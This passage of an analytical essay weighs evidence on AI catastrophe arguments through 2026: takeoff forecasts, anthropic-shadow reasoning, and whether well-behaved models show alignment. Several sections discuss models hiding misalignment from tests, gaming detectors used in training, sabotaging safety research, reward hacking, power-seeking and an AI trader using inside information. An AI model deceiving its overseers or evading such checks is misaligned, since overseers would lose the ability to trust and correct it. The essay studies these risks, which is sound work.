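The dates don't support that charge. I. J. Good wrote about machines far beyond human ability in 1965, Bostrom placed the greatest risks after superintelligence in 2014, and Yudkowsky's 2022 list described the dangerous level in terms of feats such as hacking into computers and building a smarter successor on them. All of this predates GPT-4. Even a hostile account, *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025), traces the existential-risk argument's founding premise to Good's "ultraintelligent machine". It compares the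 argument with the record of 2023 to 2025 and classes misaligned superintelligence as a speculative risk, in contrast to observable ones such as job losses.

The same paper calls the sixty years since Good wrote "Sixty Years Without Empirical Validation" of an intelligence explosion. That is true, but for nearly all of those years no machine could do useful AI research. The explosion requires such a machine, so it would not have happened in those years whether Good was right or wrong.

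The charge is stronger against what the same people said about speed and in their headlines. Bostrom wrote that superintelligence would come "shortly" after human-level AI. MIRI's later edition of Yudkowsky's list opens by calling AGI itself lethally dangerous. A reader who took these statements at face value would have given A considerable weight. If their writers now say that only superintelligence was ever the problem, they are leaving out the part of their record that did badly. They needn't give up B, but they ought to admit that A has done badly.

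Companies were changing their vocabulary at the same time. Goldman (2025) reports in *AGI talk is out in Silicon Valley’s latest vibe shift* that by late August 2025 the industry was dropping the term AGI, which it "couldn't stop talking about" only months earlier, while worries about "superpowered AI" remained. So a shift from "AGI" to a stronger term in 2025 isn't by itself evidence that people who warn of catastrophe were struggling to defend their arguments.

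B would become an excuse if its supporters accepted no evidence against it. They can avoid that by saying in advance what strong AGI must be able to do and how long a period without disaster would count against B. Suppose such a system runs for some years with real power and no disaster follows, an outcome with a probability of 0.20 if B is true and 0.98 if neither A nor B is. Leaving aside the small remainder of A, the probability of B would then fall from about 22% to about 5%. A supporter who responded that the danger begins at some still higher level would be making the retreat that critics allege. The system's good behaviour would be weaker evidence against B if it might only be biding its time.

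### Survivors always observe survival

Another objection would defend even hypothesis A. If AGI had killed everyone, nobody would be here to discuss it, so perhaps people's survival is no evidence at all.

The usual source for this idea is Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*. They consider a catastrophe that had a probability P of happening in some past period, and a probability Q that humanity would survive it if it happened. Once we take into account that we exist, the probability that it happened becomes

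PQ ÷ (1 − P + PQ).

Their example uses P = 0.5 and Q = 0.1, for something like a supervolcanic eruption. The formula gives 0.05 ÷ 0.55, or about 9%, so the true chance of the catastrophe was 5.5 times what survivors would infer from their past. This factor grows without limit as Q approaches zero, so Ćirković and colleagues say we should have "no confidence in historically based probability estimates" for events certain to wipe out humanity. They use this against a well-known argument that particle accelerators are safe because the Earth has survived billions of years of cosmic rays.

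The paper doesn't apply its argument to AI. It lists AI as a man-made risk but concentrates on natural risks such as asteroids. Scientists use craters and volcanic ash to estimate how often these natural disasters happen. Others would have to extend the argument to AGI, and several critics think it fails even for volcanoes.

In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, the philosopher Thomas (2024) argues that what we should believe depends on the evidence we have, not on whether we could have had different evidence. He asks us to imagine Jack, who belongs to a late generation on an Earth where each generation faced the same unknown chance of an eruption. Jack counts the eruptions in the geological record. Thomas agrees that if the true chance per generation were one half, and life had only a one-in-ten chance of surviving each eruption, a survivor would expect to find traces of an eruption in only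 about one generation in eleven, hence the factor of 5.5. But Jack doesn't know the true chance and has to infer it from the record.

Suppose Jack finds two eruptions in 22 generations, or one in eleven. Life would have had about a 15% chance of lasting that long if the true chance of an eruption in each generation were one in eleven, but only about one chance in 500,000 if it were one half. Jack's existence is therefore already strong evidence that eruptions are rare. With the count of eruptions included, the evidence favours one in eleven over one half by about 5,000 to 1, so Jack can treat the record as roughly accurate.

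Thomas then adds Jill, a Martian who has studied the Earth's history and would exist whatever happened there. Unlike Jack, she could have discovered that life on Earth had ended. But they know the same facts about eruptions, and the only difference is that one knows "I am Jack" and the other "I am Jill". Thomas sees no reason for that to change anyone's estimate of the risk from volcanoes. He admits that some of his assumptions about how to reason from one's own existence are controversial.

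Jessica Taylor reaches the same conclusion in *Please Do Anthropics with Actual Math*, with an example about the Cold War. Suppose a cold war is equally likely to have a 99% or a 10% chance of causing extinction. The chance of survival would be 1% in the first case and 90% in the second, so someone alive afterwards should favour the safer possibility by 90 to 1. Philosophers disagree about whether to give extra weight to possible worlds with more people in them. Taylor got 90 to 1 under both of the main theories, because the worlds where humanity survives all contain the same number of people.

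In *Against Anthropic Shadow*, Toby Crisford found that he could make the original argument work only by adding two assumptions, a very large number of planets with observers and a very specific choice of which observers to count oneself among. He pointed out that Bostrom himself has warned against conclusions that depend heavily on that choice.

The critics are more convincing here, especially about AI, because most of what hypothesis A predicts would leave witnesses. A takeoff is a change in what AI can do, and people could see it before any disaster, at least if it took more than a few days. People could also survive an AI's attempt to take control, either because it failed or because it left them alive but powerless. Taylor credits Michael Vassar with a similar point, that nuclear war probably wouldn't kill everyone, so if such wars were likely, we should expect to find the remains of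 one. Even someone who fully accepts the anthropic shadow can therefore count the absence of a takeoff against A.

### Evidence on takeoff in 2026

For some months after GPT-5, many forecasters moved toward Sacks's view. At the start of 2025, forecasters on Metaculus expected strong AGI in July 2031, but a year later they expected it in November 2033. 80,000 Hours, a careers charity with a podcast about AI, set out the reasons in January 2026. Training on maths and code, where a computer can check the answers, hadn't made models much better at messier tasks such as booking a flight. More than two thirds of the improvement in "reasoning" models came from letting them think for longer, which is expensive to keep increasing. *AI 2027*'s first forecasting model had also left out the fact that improvements get harder to find once researchers have made the easy ones. Including it made the forecasts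 a year or two later.

These were real reasons to doubt a fast takeoff, and better ones than the closeness of benchmark scores. But new evidence on the other side appeared almost at once. In February, Anthropic and OpenAI released major models on the same day, and both said that the models had been instrumental in their own development. 80,000 Hours added an update saying that forecasts were suddenly short again, but warned that the mood usually changes more than the technology does.

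METR, which evaluates AI systems, measures progress by the time a task would take a skilled person. A model's "time horizon" is the length of task it completes with a 50% success rate. METR had estimated that horizons doubled every seven months, or grew about 3.3-fold a year. Early in 2026, after METR had revised its measurements, *METR Time Horizons* put the growth at about tenfold a year, a doubling about every 3.6 months. It forecast that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once companies were spending a sizeable share of their computing on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. METR itself later wrote that the abilities that matter for AI research were growing quickly and becoming harder to measure.

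In the week of Sacks's post, *AI #129* reported a prediction by the forecaster Nikola Jurkovic that this growth would speed up. METR's revised figures also suggested faster growth, though it seems to have begun before he wrote. If the horizon kept doubling every 3.6 months, it would grow from one hour to a working week of 40 hours in about nineteen months, and to a working year of 2,000 hours in a little over three years. That would be extremely fast, but it wouldn't be an explosion in Good's sense, in which the doubling time would keep getting shorter. A single drop from seven months to 3.6 is consistent with either the start of an explosion or a one-time jump to a faster steady trend.

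The measure is also narrow. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* points out that the tasks are mostly software engineering, while people who share the graph often suggest that AI is about to replace a large part of office work. This limitation matters less for takeoff than for the job market, because software is a large part of AI research and a takeoff could start there.

In September 2026, OpenAI reported that its research staff were getting 3.1 days of agent work for each day they worked themselves, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. In a second post that day, OpenAI's chief scientist wrote that no company had solved alignment well enough to keep going at full speed. Kahn's (2026) *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* reported that he also called for voluntary slowdowns by companies and mandatory safety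 rules.

The tasks that agents can't do limit how much agents can speed up research, so three days of agent work for each human day doesn't mean that research goes four times as fast. If AI instantly did half of the work in a research project and people did the rest at their old speed, research would go only twice as fast, however many agents worked on it. The actual gain could be smaller, because somebody has to check the results, or larger, if cheap agents let researchers try ideas that they would never have had time for. OpenAI's researchers were still working alongside the agents in September 2026, so the loop that Good described hadn't closed.

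Sacks's observations about competition held up better than the conclusion he drew from them. Six months after his post, no model was far ahead of the others. 80,000 Hours noted that twelve days after the two big releases of February 2026, Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.6, which matched or beat them on important benchmarks of practical work at a quarter of the cost.

But comparisons of public models leave out unreleased ones, such as the internal OpenAI model that did so well in the olympiads. Sacks had also treated close competition and rapid self-improvement as incompatible, but several companies can speed up at the same time.

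Forecasters have changed their dates too often for any one date to carry much weight. *AI 2027*, according to 80,000 Hours, had a superhuman AI programmer arriving about a year and a half earlier than its forecasters expected when it was published, and a correction later moved their dates back. The years from 2028 to 2032 may be decisive, according to the podcast, because until 2032 AI companies can grow quickly by drawing chips, electricity and technical staff away from other uses. If current growth continues, AI will take a huge share of all three by then, and further progress will depend on producing more of them, which is slower.

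People can test the idea of a fast takeoff without relying on any of these dates. If AI comes to do the work of the best AI researchers and several years then pass without superintelligence, Good's intelligence explosion will have failed to happen even though its starting condition was met. That would be a much harder test of the takeoff theory than the four months between o3 and GPT-5.

The evidence of 2026 can be added to the earlier calculation, which left A at about 2%, B at about 22% and neither at about 76%. Faster progress doesn't favour catastrophe over the possibility that AI becomes extremely powerful and stays safe, because it would be unsurprising in either case. But "neither" also includes the possibility that AI never becomes powerful enough to be dangerous, in which case faster progress is less likely. If the faster growth in time horizons was one and a half times as likely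 under A or B as under neither, the total risk rises from about 24% to about 32%, slightly above the 30% it started from. The factor of one and a half is as much a guess as the other inputs, but it shows that a small adjustment would cancel the reduction in risk from an uneventful arrival.

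## Late 2025: whether well-behaved models are evidence about stronger ones

By November 2025, AI models mostly followed instructions, and some researchers who had studied them closely thought they had fairly good values. This is a different kind of evidence from the lack of a catastrophe in the months after AGI, which might only mean that the AI was too weak to do much harm. Good conduct seems to be evidence about an AI's aims, which are the subject of the second premise of the catastrophe argument. The lack of a catastrophe was barely evidence against hypothesis B, that disaster follows by default from AGI in the strong sense, but good conduct does count against it if it is also evidence about the aims of stronger AI.

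### Safe because limited

The dispute goes back to December 2023, when Thane Ruthenis, in *Current AIs Provide Nearly No Data Relevant to AGI Alignment*, accepted the good news about language models but denied that it applied to AGI. The catastrophe arguments, he wrote, concern agents that foresee the results of their actions and choose the actions that best serve their aims. The only known agents of this kind are humans, who deceive each other and fight bitterly over small differences in values. If language models don't plot, that shows they aren't agents of this kind and leaves open whether such agents would plot. He compared drawing conclusions about AGI from language models to studying gorillas' brains to win a moral debate with a human.

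He thought developers could make language models a thousand times bigger, with the same training, without risking human extinction. But he thought such models would never invent new fields of science by themselves, because that takes the same sort of planning that makes an agent dangerous. He called the limit on what they could do and the limit on the harm they could do "the same limit". He worried in particular that a researcher might correctly conclude that language models are safe, later change their design to get round some weakness, and not notice that the change had removed the property that made them safe.

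One commenter replying to Ruthenis said "nearly no data" was "pretty overstated". The commenter argued first that AI needn't be smarter than people to transform research, since well-aligned AI with exactly human abilities, running cheaply at a hundred times human speed, could do far more alignment research in a year than people had done so far. Second, a language model might be able to make complicated plans only by writing them out, where people could read them. The commenter gave about a 15% chance that AI could automate research while being unable to plot silently. Another commenter thought the chance was much higher, and a third warned that training would probably teach models to leave incriminating thoughts out of what they wrote.

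The first commenter would have accepted the milder claim that ordinary chatbots' lack of catastrophic behaviour isn't much evidence about more powerful systems. Ruthenis conceded that his title might not have been accurate and that current models provide some data on how training shapes a system.

Another critic argued that language models might have needed to be as wilful as chimpanzees, which do tricks mainly for treats, to be as useful as they are. The critic took the fact that they didn't as evidence, with a likelihood ratio between 1.5 and 2, that AI can greatly speed up science without dangerous planning. Someone who initially thought this 50% likely would now think it 60% to 67% likely, a modest but meaningful increase.

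### Testing the argument against 2026

Ruthenis had tied the safety of language models to a ceiling on what they could discover, so later discoveries test his argument. AI has since solved some famous open problems. According to Willison (2026), these include the Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations of fluid flow, which OpenAI resolved with an unreleased model. These results make the claim that language models are "not going to do anything really interesting" look wrong. If AI passed the ceiling and stayed safe, then the limit on what it could discover was not also the limit on how dangerous it could be.

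Ruthenis wrote in *Thane Ruthenis's Shortform* in September 2026 that AI's mathematical results so far were "conceptually stale", meaning that they combined known pieces in known ways, with an amount of labour that no human had managed. He found it telling that AI had settled a problem as big as Navier–Stokes before contributing even a small new concept. He expected existing methods to make AI far better than people at hacking, at the current style of AI research and at "workmanlike" mathematics, but not capable of killing everyone.

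This is consistent with what he wrote in 2023 about inventing whole fields rather than solving problems that people had already posed. But it depends on a judgement about which ideas are new, and experts differ about that. In March 2026 the computer scientist Donald Knuth learned that Anthropic's Claude had solved a problem he had been working on for several weeks. Willison records that Knuth called it a "dramatic advance in automatic deduction and creative problem solving".

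A commenter on the September post suggested a cleaner test. Developers would train a large model on data with all mention of general relativity removed, give it one textbook on the subject, and then set it research tasks that a competent graduate student could do. The commenter expected the model to fail. People could at least check the result, unlike a verdict on whether a proof feels new.

The bigger gap in Ruthenis's later argument is the step from "no new concepts" to "no extinction", which one reply pointed out he had skipped. Chatbots have already formed close relationships with people worldwide, and somebody could train one that has a hidden agenda and occasionally hints at what its users should do. Another reply said that an AI in charge of several countries' weapons, factories and biological laboratories could kill billions of people in "boring traditional ways". Ruthenis answered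 that such an AI would need to coordinate a long campaign without anyone noticing, which he thinks language models can't do, and that people would need five years or more to hand over that much machinery. He expected the attempt to end in a major disaster that some people survive.

So his reassurance has become narrower. In 2023 his main worry about the existing kind of AI was that people would misuse it for surveillance or sabotage. In 2026 he also allowed that the AI itself could cause a global disaster. He never offered reassurance about later kinds of AI. In *A Bear Case* (2025), he expected that no known way of improving AI would reach AGI, but that once somebody built it, everyone would by default die within a year. In a comment under Zvi Mowshowitz's September 2025 post, he gave about a 20% chance that language models would become transformative or cause extinction after all.

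The story about the researcher who doesn't check again is the part of his 2023 argument that holds up best. He had promised safety only if developers kept the training methods of the time, but by 2026 they relied far more on reinforcement learning and let models work for hours or days without supervision. Someone who had shown that the chatbots of 2023 didn't plot would have to show it again for these agents.

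### Alignment by default

Other people took the same good conduct as a sign that alignment was turning out to be easy. The case for "alignment by default", which appeared on the forum LessWrong in November 2025, starts from a fear that hadn't come true, that an AI rewarded for some measurable stand-in for what developers want would come to value the stand-in. Developers had used more and more reinforcement learning, and on the whole their models had become better at doing what developers meant.

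Optimists also thought the best-known examples of misconduct were less alarming than they looked. In one experiment, an AI stock trader acted on inside information after its managers hinted that they badly needed a profit. When the experimenters told it clearly whether to do this, it nearly always complied. Models also did much of their reasoning in writing, and nobody had seen them plan a takeover there.

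Optimists expect the idea of goodness that models pick up from human writing to carry over to stronger models. Before developers reward a model for anything, they train it on a vast amount of writing about what people consider kind, honest and fair, so later training only has to steer it towards a concept it has already learned. Each well-behaved model can then help supervise a slightly stronger one.

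Some disputed that current models behaved well. In *San Diego Alignment Workshop 2025 Opening Remarks*, given the same month, Gleave (2025) described deception and flattery serious enough that companies had to withdraw models. He also cited controlled experiments in which models trained on real coding tasks learned to sabotage alignment research. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) still counted dishonesty and reward hacking (earning reward by cheating) as unsolved problems. It also rejected the idea that alignment was already good enough for AI to take over alignment research.

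Part of this dispute is about how to describe a failure. Suppose a model can't read a document and makes up a quotation from it. A more capable model should do this less often if the cause is confusion, but may do it more convincingly if the quotation is a deliberate lie meant to make the model look competent.

The absence of takeover plans from models' written reasoning is good evidence about models that can't keep their plans out of it. It is weaker evidence about later models, even honest ones, because a system may not seek power until it can see what power would be useful for. One critic compared this to a chess program, which doesn't steer towards good endgames until it can tell which endgames are good. Optimists replied that language models were trained on a lot of text about AI seeking power and can already reason well about many harder things. That is a fair point about whether models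 know of the idea, but a weaker one about whether acting on it would help them yet.

### Easy versions of the problem

Evan Hubinger leads a team at Anthropic that tries to find flaws in the company's alignment work. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Hubinger (2025) agreed with the optimists about existing models. If he had to choose between the considered values of Claude 3 Opus, an older Anthropic model, and those of a typical human, he would probably pick Claude's. But he remained very worried because he thought developers had met only the easy versions of the alignment problem.

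They are easy partly because people can still read what a model did and judge whether it was acceptable. Developers find faults this way and train them out. When a model does things that no human can follow, developers lose their source of correct answers. In *Alignment is not solved*, a 2026 newsletter post, Leike compared working in that situation to "hill-climbing on an eval that you can't look at", that is, trying to improve a model's test results without knowing which answers are right. He added that his team had made little progress on difficult tasks without clear answers, despite working on them for much of 2025.

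The misaligned models have also been easy to recognise. They wrote down their bad reasoning and misbehaved openly, and researchers could bring the behaviour out with invented scenarios. Hubinger doesn't expect this to last. He argues that a weak model can try to act as it imagines a real superintelligence would, but will do so badly, so training favours simpler characters, such as fictional robots. A stronger model would play the superintelligence better and might earn more reward for it. If that character is also misaligned, the model will be much better at hiding it than a model playing a robot from a film.

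He worries most about training AIs on long tasks, such as running a business for years, which developers had hardly begun to do. An AI doing such work has to gather money and influence and avoid being switched off, so the training rewards it for seeking power. Enough of this training could produce an agent with long-term goals of its own, and most such agents would have a reason to pretend to be aligned. Once an agent is pretending, rewards based on results no longer change its real goals, because it earns the rewards whatever those goals are.

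At the start of 2024 he had given rough chances that each of three routes would turn out to be catastrophic.

| Route to misalignment | Early 2024 | November 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Learning to predict text is enough by itself | 5–10% | 1–5% |
| Reinforcement learning picks out a misaligned character | 10–15% | No new figure |
| Training on long tasks in the real world | 20–25% | No new figure, still his greatest concern |

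He lowered the first figure because companies had built far bigger text predictors and none had become an agent with its own aims. This seems the right way to learn from good behaviour. It should lower the estimate for a danger that would have appeared by now, but have much less effect on the estimate for a danger that depends on conditions developers haven't yet created.

Optimists replied that no superintelligence has written any of the text that models learn from, so a model playing a superintelligence would still be a human-level character that people could catch. They thought a model that has learned to accept correction would keep accepting it. Above all, they denied that capability would jump sharply, since each aligned model would help align a successor only slightly more capable than itself.

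Hubinger agreed that this was the main hope, but said it also shows where a misaligned model could do the most damage. Even a misaligned model that couldn't take over the world could quietly sabotage safety research, give its successor its own aims, and leave the rest to that successor. He also thought the gap between successive models was growing, but a critic replied that it was roughly constant by common measures that combine benchmark scores.

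The plan of having each model align the next depends heavily on how reliable each step is. If each step preserves alignment 99% of the time, ten steps in a row preserve it about 90% of the time. At 95% per step, that falls to about 60%. These figures assume that mistakes are never corrected. The plan does better if models can repair faults they inherit, and it may do worse if a faulty model hides its faults from the people checking it.

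### Imitation and ruthlessness

Steven Byrnes (2026), in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, starts from a different place and reaches a more pessimistic conclusion. He expects artificial superintelligence (ASI) to lie, cheat and steal whenever that benefits it, and not to care who lives or dies. He admits that this is a strange and specific thing to expect, so he asks how an AI could do anything impressive at all. An AI that acted at random would never found a company or invent a science, so something must explain how it finds the actions that work.

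He sees only two explanations that work in practice. An AI may imitate people, doing what a skilled person would do in its place. Or it may want certain outcomes and search for whatever brings them about, which he calls consequentialism. Imitation gives decent behaviour because most people aren't ruthless, but the search for outcomes has no such check. It turns "it's bad to lie" into "it's bad to get caught lying", and a wish for someone to be happy into a reason to drug them. He says people who built such systems before language models became dominant will remember how often the systems found loopholes.

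Byrnes argues that today's models behave well because they get nearly all their abilities from imitation, and that much stronger AI can't get its abilities this way. Humanity built language, science and industry without anyone to copy, and he thinks an AI would have to do the same to go as far beyond us. Either developers will modify language models until they search for ways to get results, or somebody will replace them with another kind of AI that does. He expects the second, but thinks either would lead to ruthless AI unless someone invents a way to prevent it.

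A commenter argued for a position in between. Reinforcement learning already supplies a growing share of what language models can do, the commenter said, and a model that began by imitating people might keep humanlike values as it learned to pursue results, since most people pursue results without being sociopaths. Byrnes replied with a thought experiment in which millions of language models spend thousands of years in a sealed box with a simulated world. To build a new science, they would need some way to decide which new ideas to keep. He thinks only results could guide that choice for so long without errors piling up, and that the influence of the original human text would fade over the centuries.

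That is plausible over thousands of years, but people could build superintelligence long before the influence faded, and he doesn't say how quickly it would fade. His argument better supports the claim that imitation can't fully explain a superintelligence than the claim that none of imitation's influence would remain.

The mathematical proofs AI found in 2026 complicate Byrnes's argument. If AI found them mainly by imitation, then imitation can go further beyond human work than he suggested. If it found them mainly by searching for results, then AI can be good at such searches without being obviously ruthless, at least in mathematics. The second possibility is only weak reassurance, because Byrnes doesn't object to AI being ruthless at chess or chip design, where nobody gets hurt, and looking for a proof is similar. The public also knows little about how OpenAI's unreleased model behaves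 outside mathematics.

### When good behaviour is informative

The more likely a misaligned model would be to reveal its misalignment, the stronger the evidence of alignment when a model behaves well. Suppose that, before testing a model, someone thinks there is a 50% chance it is aligned, a 40% chance it is misaligned and bad at hiding it, and a 10% chance it is misaligned and good at hiding it. Aligned models and good hiders always pass the test, and bad hiders pass one time in twenty.

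| | Before testing | After one pass | After many passes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Aligned | 50% | 81% | 83% |
| Misaligned, hides it badly | 40% | 3% | 0% |
| Misaligned, hides it well | 10% | 16% | 17% |

Passing the first test lowers the total chance of misalignment from 50% to 19%, almost entirely because models that are bad at hiding misalignment would have failed. Further passes lower it very little, and even a thousand can't bring it below 17%, because models that are good at hiding misalignment pass every test.

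A long clean record is therefore more reassuring when fewer misaligned models could hide their misalignment. Suppose the chance of alignment before testing is still 50%, and the chance that the model is misaligned but good at hiding it is 1%, a high estimate for a 2023 chatbot that forgot everything between conversations. Enough clean tests would then raise the chance of alignment to 98%. If the chance of a good hider were 30%, as it might be for a much more capable model, the same record would raise the chance of alignment to only about 63%. As in Bostrom's treacherous turn, good behaviour is therefore the strongest evidence of alignment in weak models, which could also do the least damage.

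Good behaviour can also mislead without any deception, as with Bostrom's AI that wanted only to make its sponsor happy. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Nate Soares, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compared a slight flaw in a weak AI's aims to the human taste for sugar and fat, which led our ancestors to eat healthily until people invented Oreos. No test of an AI's honesty would reveal such a flaw, because the AI isn't hiding anything.

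A series of successively stronger models that all behave well is better evidence than one such model, because a fault that grows with ability should appear as a trend. But the series has to pass the thresholds that matter, which, if Hubinger is right, are when people can no longer check a model's work and when developers train it on long tasks in the real world. Ten generations of good behaviour before either threshold would be weaker evidence than one generation beyond both.

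### Evidence besides behaviour

To tell an aligned model from one that hides its misalignment well, researchers need evidence that is hard for the model to control. The most direct approach is interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model. Hubinger points out that a more capable model can get better at acting aligned during a test, but it isn't clear whether it can get better at not thinking about the fact that it is acting.

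Suppose a method of this kind flags 70% of misaligned models and 5% of aligned ones. If a model has passed one behavioural test, as in the table, and the method then doesn't flag it, the chance that it is a good hider falls from 16% to about 6%. Many more behavioural tests could not have lowered that chance as far.

To check whether the method really catches 70%, researchers need models whose aims they already know. So they deliberately build misaligned ones, which they call model organisms, after lab species such as fruit flies. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* describes how these models let researchers see how easily misalignment arises and measure how well their remedies work. But the models may not resemble ones that become misaligned on their own, so a method may find a fault that researchers planted and miss one that arose over months of training.

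Developers can also spoil the evidence by using the detector in training. If they train a model until a detector no longer finds bad aims, they may have removed those aims, or they may have taught the model to have them in a form the detector misses. The reading is clean in both cases, so developers get much stronger evidence if they keep at least one detector out of training.

None of this helps much with an AI that has nothing to hide yet, like people who lived before Oreos existed. Researchers would need to predict how such a model's aims will lead it to act in situations that nobody has checked. Hubinger wants a science in which researchers predict what a given kind of training will produce and then test those predictions. They could start with his greatest worry by training small models to run simulated businesses for profit and checking whether the models then act greedily in unrelated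 work.

A similar experiment would bear on the disagreement between Byrnes and the optimists. Researchers could start with a model that imitates people and increase the share of its training that rewards only results. If the model became steadily more ruthless as that share rose, Byrnes's prediction would look much more plausible. If it still behaved well after a large increase, including on tasks where cheating improves its results and nobody is watching, that would be better evidence for alignment by default than any number of pleasant conversations.

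## Early 2026: the case in Nature and the search for milestones better than AGI

While researchers argued about whether models had good aims, more people announced that AGI had arrived. *2026*, published by the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital on 14 January, defines AGI as "the ability to figure things out". This takes knowledge, reasoning, and the ability to keep trying until something works, and Sequoia thought coding agents had just acquired the last of these. In its main example, a founder asks an agent to find someone to handle relations with software developers. The agent searches job titles, which reveal little, then turns to recordings of conference talks. It narrows the search to three candidates, rules out two, and drafts an email to the third, all in 31 minutes.

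Sequoia said that it was an investor with no authority to propose a technical definition, and that agents still made things up and lost track of what they were doing. It estimated that they could work reliably for about half an hour. Its definition sets no minimum for how often an AI has to figure things out, so a system that often fails can still meet it.

In late February, *AGI is Here* (Worley, 2026) set a higher bar. Gordon Worley, who has followed the debate about AGI for 25 years, listed what he would have expected of AGI if asked in 2018: original reasoning, planning, achieving goals (including intermediate ones that the system sets itself), and enough flexibility to attempt most tasks a human can. He thought Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 clearly met the first three. He considered the fourth debatable because neither could make a peanut butter sandwich, though he blamed the equipment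 around the models more than the models themselves. He called the result "minimum viable AGI".

Tyler Cowen had announced AGI calmly, but Worley meant his announcement as an alarm. He hoped it would push people to reduce the risk of extinction, for instance by agreeing to a pause. One commenter warned him against crying wolf, since people who heard that AGI was here and then found the product underwhelming might stop listening. The concern is valid, because if people who fear catastrophe announce AGI early and nothing happens, their critics can point to a failed prediction, even if those who announced it never thought this kind of AGI was dangerous.

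### The argument in Nature

On 2 February, between those two announcements, Nature published the comment in which Chen and colleagues (two philosophers, a computer scientist and a linguist) argued that AI already has human-level intelligence. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig had made a similar claim in 2023, but mostly by pointing to what language models could do. Chen and colleagues gave more attention to how to judge whether an AI has human-level intelligence.

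They informally define a generally intelligent system as one that can do "almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do". Such a system needs breadth, meaning ability in several areas such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and depth, meaning strong performance in each. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes them as saying that any exact threshold for breadth and depth is "inevitably arbitrary", but that people can recognise clear cases without one. For example, humans have general intelligence and a pocket calculator does not, however good it is at arithmetic.

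They also set out what general intelligence does not require, according to Erika Johnson, who wrote about the comment for their university. A system doesn't have to be perfect, since experts make mistakes in their own fields, and it doesn't have to master everything, since no person does. It also doesn't have to work like a human brain or surpass people, which would make it superintelligent.

The argument's central step is an inference to the best explanation, which means accepting whatever best explains what we observe. We conclude that a colleague is intelligent by talking to her and watching her solve problems, without looking inside her head, because nothing else explains her behaviour as well. Chen and colleagues say we should judge models in the same way and not demand more of them than we demand of each other.

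The Nature article sorts the evidence into three tiers. The lowest is adequate conversation, as in a Turing test. The next is expert performance, such as gold medals in olympiads and PhD-level problems in several fields. The highest is revolutionary scientific discovery, which the article doesn't require for AGI because few humans manage it. It argues that the best models of early 2026 had reached the first two tiers. AI's later results in mathematics arguably reach the third.

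For the lowest tier, Johnson cites a Turing test from March 2025 in which judges took GPT-4.5 for a human 73% of the time, much more often than they did the actual humans. This is an odd result for a test of humanlike intelligence, because a perfect imitation would pass for human only as often as people do. GPT-4.5 must have been doing something extra, perhaps giving judges what they expected a person to say. Quattrociocchi and colleagues point out that Eugene Goostman, a far simpler program, reportedly passed a Turing test by exploiting conversational cues and the judges' gullibility. The expert tier is better evidence, because it is much harder to get through an olympiad problem that way.

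### Oracles and autonomy

Chen and colleagues accept that language models don't form independent goals, and that even coding agents usually act only after a user gives them a task. But they say intelligence doesn't require autonomy. They compare models to the oracle at Delphi, understood as a system that answers accurately but only when asked. They say autonomy matters for moral responsibility, which is a separate question.

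They likewise say that requiring a body for intelligence is a bias in favour of humans. The physicist Stephen Hawking dealt with the world almost entirely through text and synthesised speech, and people would call an alien intelligent even if it spoke to us only by radio.

Several readers of Daily Nous, a philosophy blog, found these answers too quick. Will Conner thought that a generally intelligent system might have to form new goals in unfamiliar situations, and that the oracle comparison assumes it doesn't. Daniel Story pointed out that the definition is about what humans can do, so it is strange to say that counting physical tasks is biased. Both have a point, though the word "almost" in the definition allows some exceptions.

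Chen and colleagues call the present "remarkable and concerning". They say AI systems are becoming more autonomous, and that although this doesn't make them more intelligent, it makes responsible design and shared governance urgent. David Danks, one of Chen's co-authors, told Johnson that developers are building systems that can have dramatic effects on the world with no human in between.

So Chen and colleagues worry about the property they leave out of their definition, and the catastrophe argument needs it too. The argument's second premise is about systems that pursue their aims through changing circumstances, and its third is about systems that prevail when people resist, and an oracle does neither. The first premise requires AI that surpasses people, which their definition doesn't require either. Someone could accept everything they say about intelligence and learn almost nothing about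 whether any of the three premises is true.

That doesn't make an oracle safe, because it takes little work to turn one into an agent. A short program can ask the oracle what to do next, carry out the answer, report what happened and ask again. If the answers are good enough, the program will work competently towards whatever goal its user typed in. Agents like the ones Sequoia praised work roughly this way. The program gives the system the power to act but not lasting aims of its own, so it brings an oracle closer to meeting the third premise than the second. However, a system that spends months pursuing a badly worded goal could do much the same damage as one with bad aims.

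Researchers had published surprisingly little about how far this autonomy extends. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (October 2026) examined three studies of agency from 2025 and found only a weak positive signal in narrow domains. The models had completed coding and other technical tasks on their own, but none of the studies tested whether this ability carries over to weapons engineering or manipulating people. The models were also old by then, so the assessment is better evidence of what researchers had tested than of what the newest systems could do.

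### Whether people and models are comparable

In April, Nature published a reply by Vannacci (2026), *AI and the human mind*, which denied that people and models are comparable black boxes, meaning systems we can judge only by their outputs. Vannacci argued that we attribute intelligence to people because we have no other explanation for what they do. He thought we do have another explanation for language models, because engineers built them to predict text by statistical optimisation, and that this is enough to explain their behaviour. In *Intelligenza umana e LLM*, a longer version in Italian, he grants that it is often hard to trace how a model reached a particular answer, but says that being complex does not make a system mysterious.

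His description of how developers train a model reveals little about what the model has learned. We also know roughly how evolution produced the human brain, by favouring genes that left more copies of themselves, and that doesn't mean people aren't intelligent. Vannacci says that AGI is possible in principle, but that establishing it would require showing that a system's known mechanism can't fully account for its behaviour. Everything a computer does follows from its mechanism, so no computer could meet this standard.

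Tim Maudlin, a philosopher, made a better version of the objection in the comments at Daily Nous. He agreed that we infer intelligence from behaviour, but said the inference should use everything we know. A glance is normally enough to tell that a piece of fruit in a grocery shop grew on a plant, but not if you know that many people have spent a long time making convincing fakes. Engineers worked hard to make models produce humanlike text, so humanlike text from a model is weaker evidence of intelligence than the same text from a person. Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, similarly calls it circular to build and evaluate a system with the same tests.

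This is a good reason to discount the 73%, but it is a weaker objection to results that don't depend on looking human, such as a mathematical proof that has survived checking.

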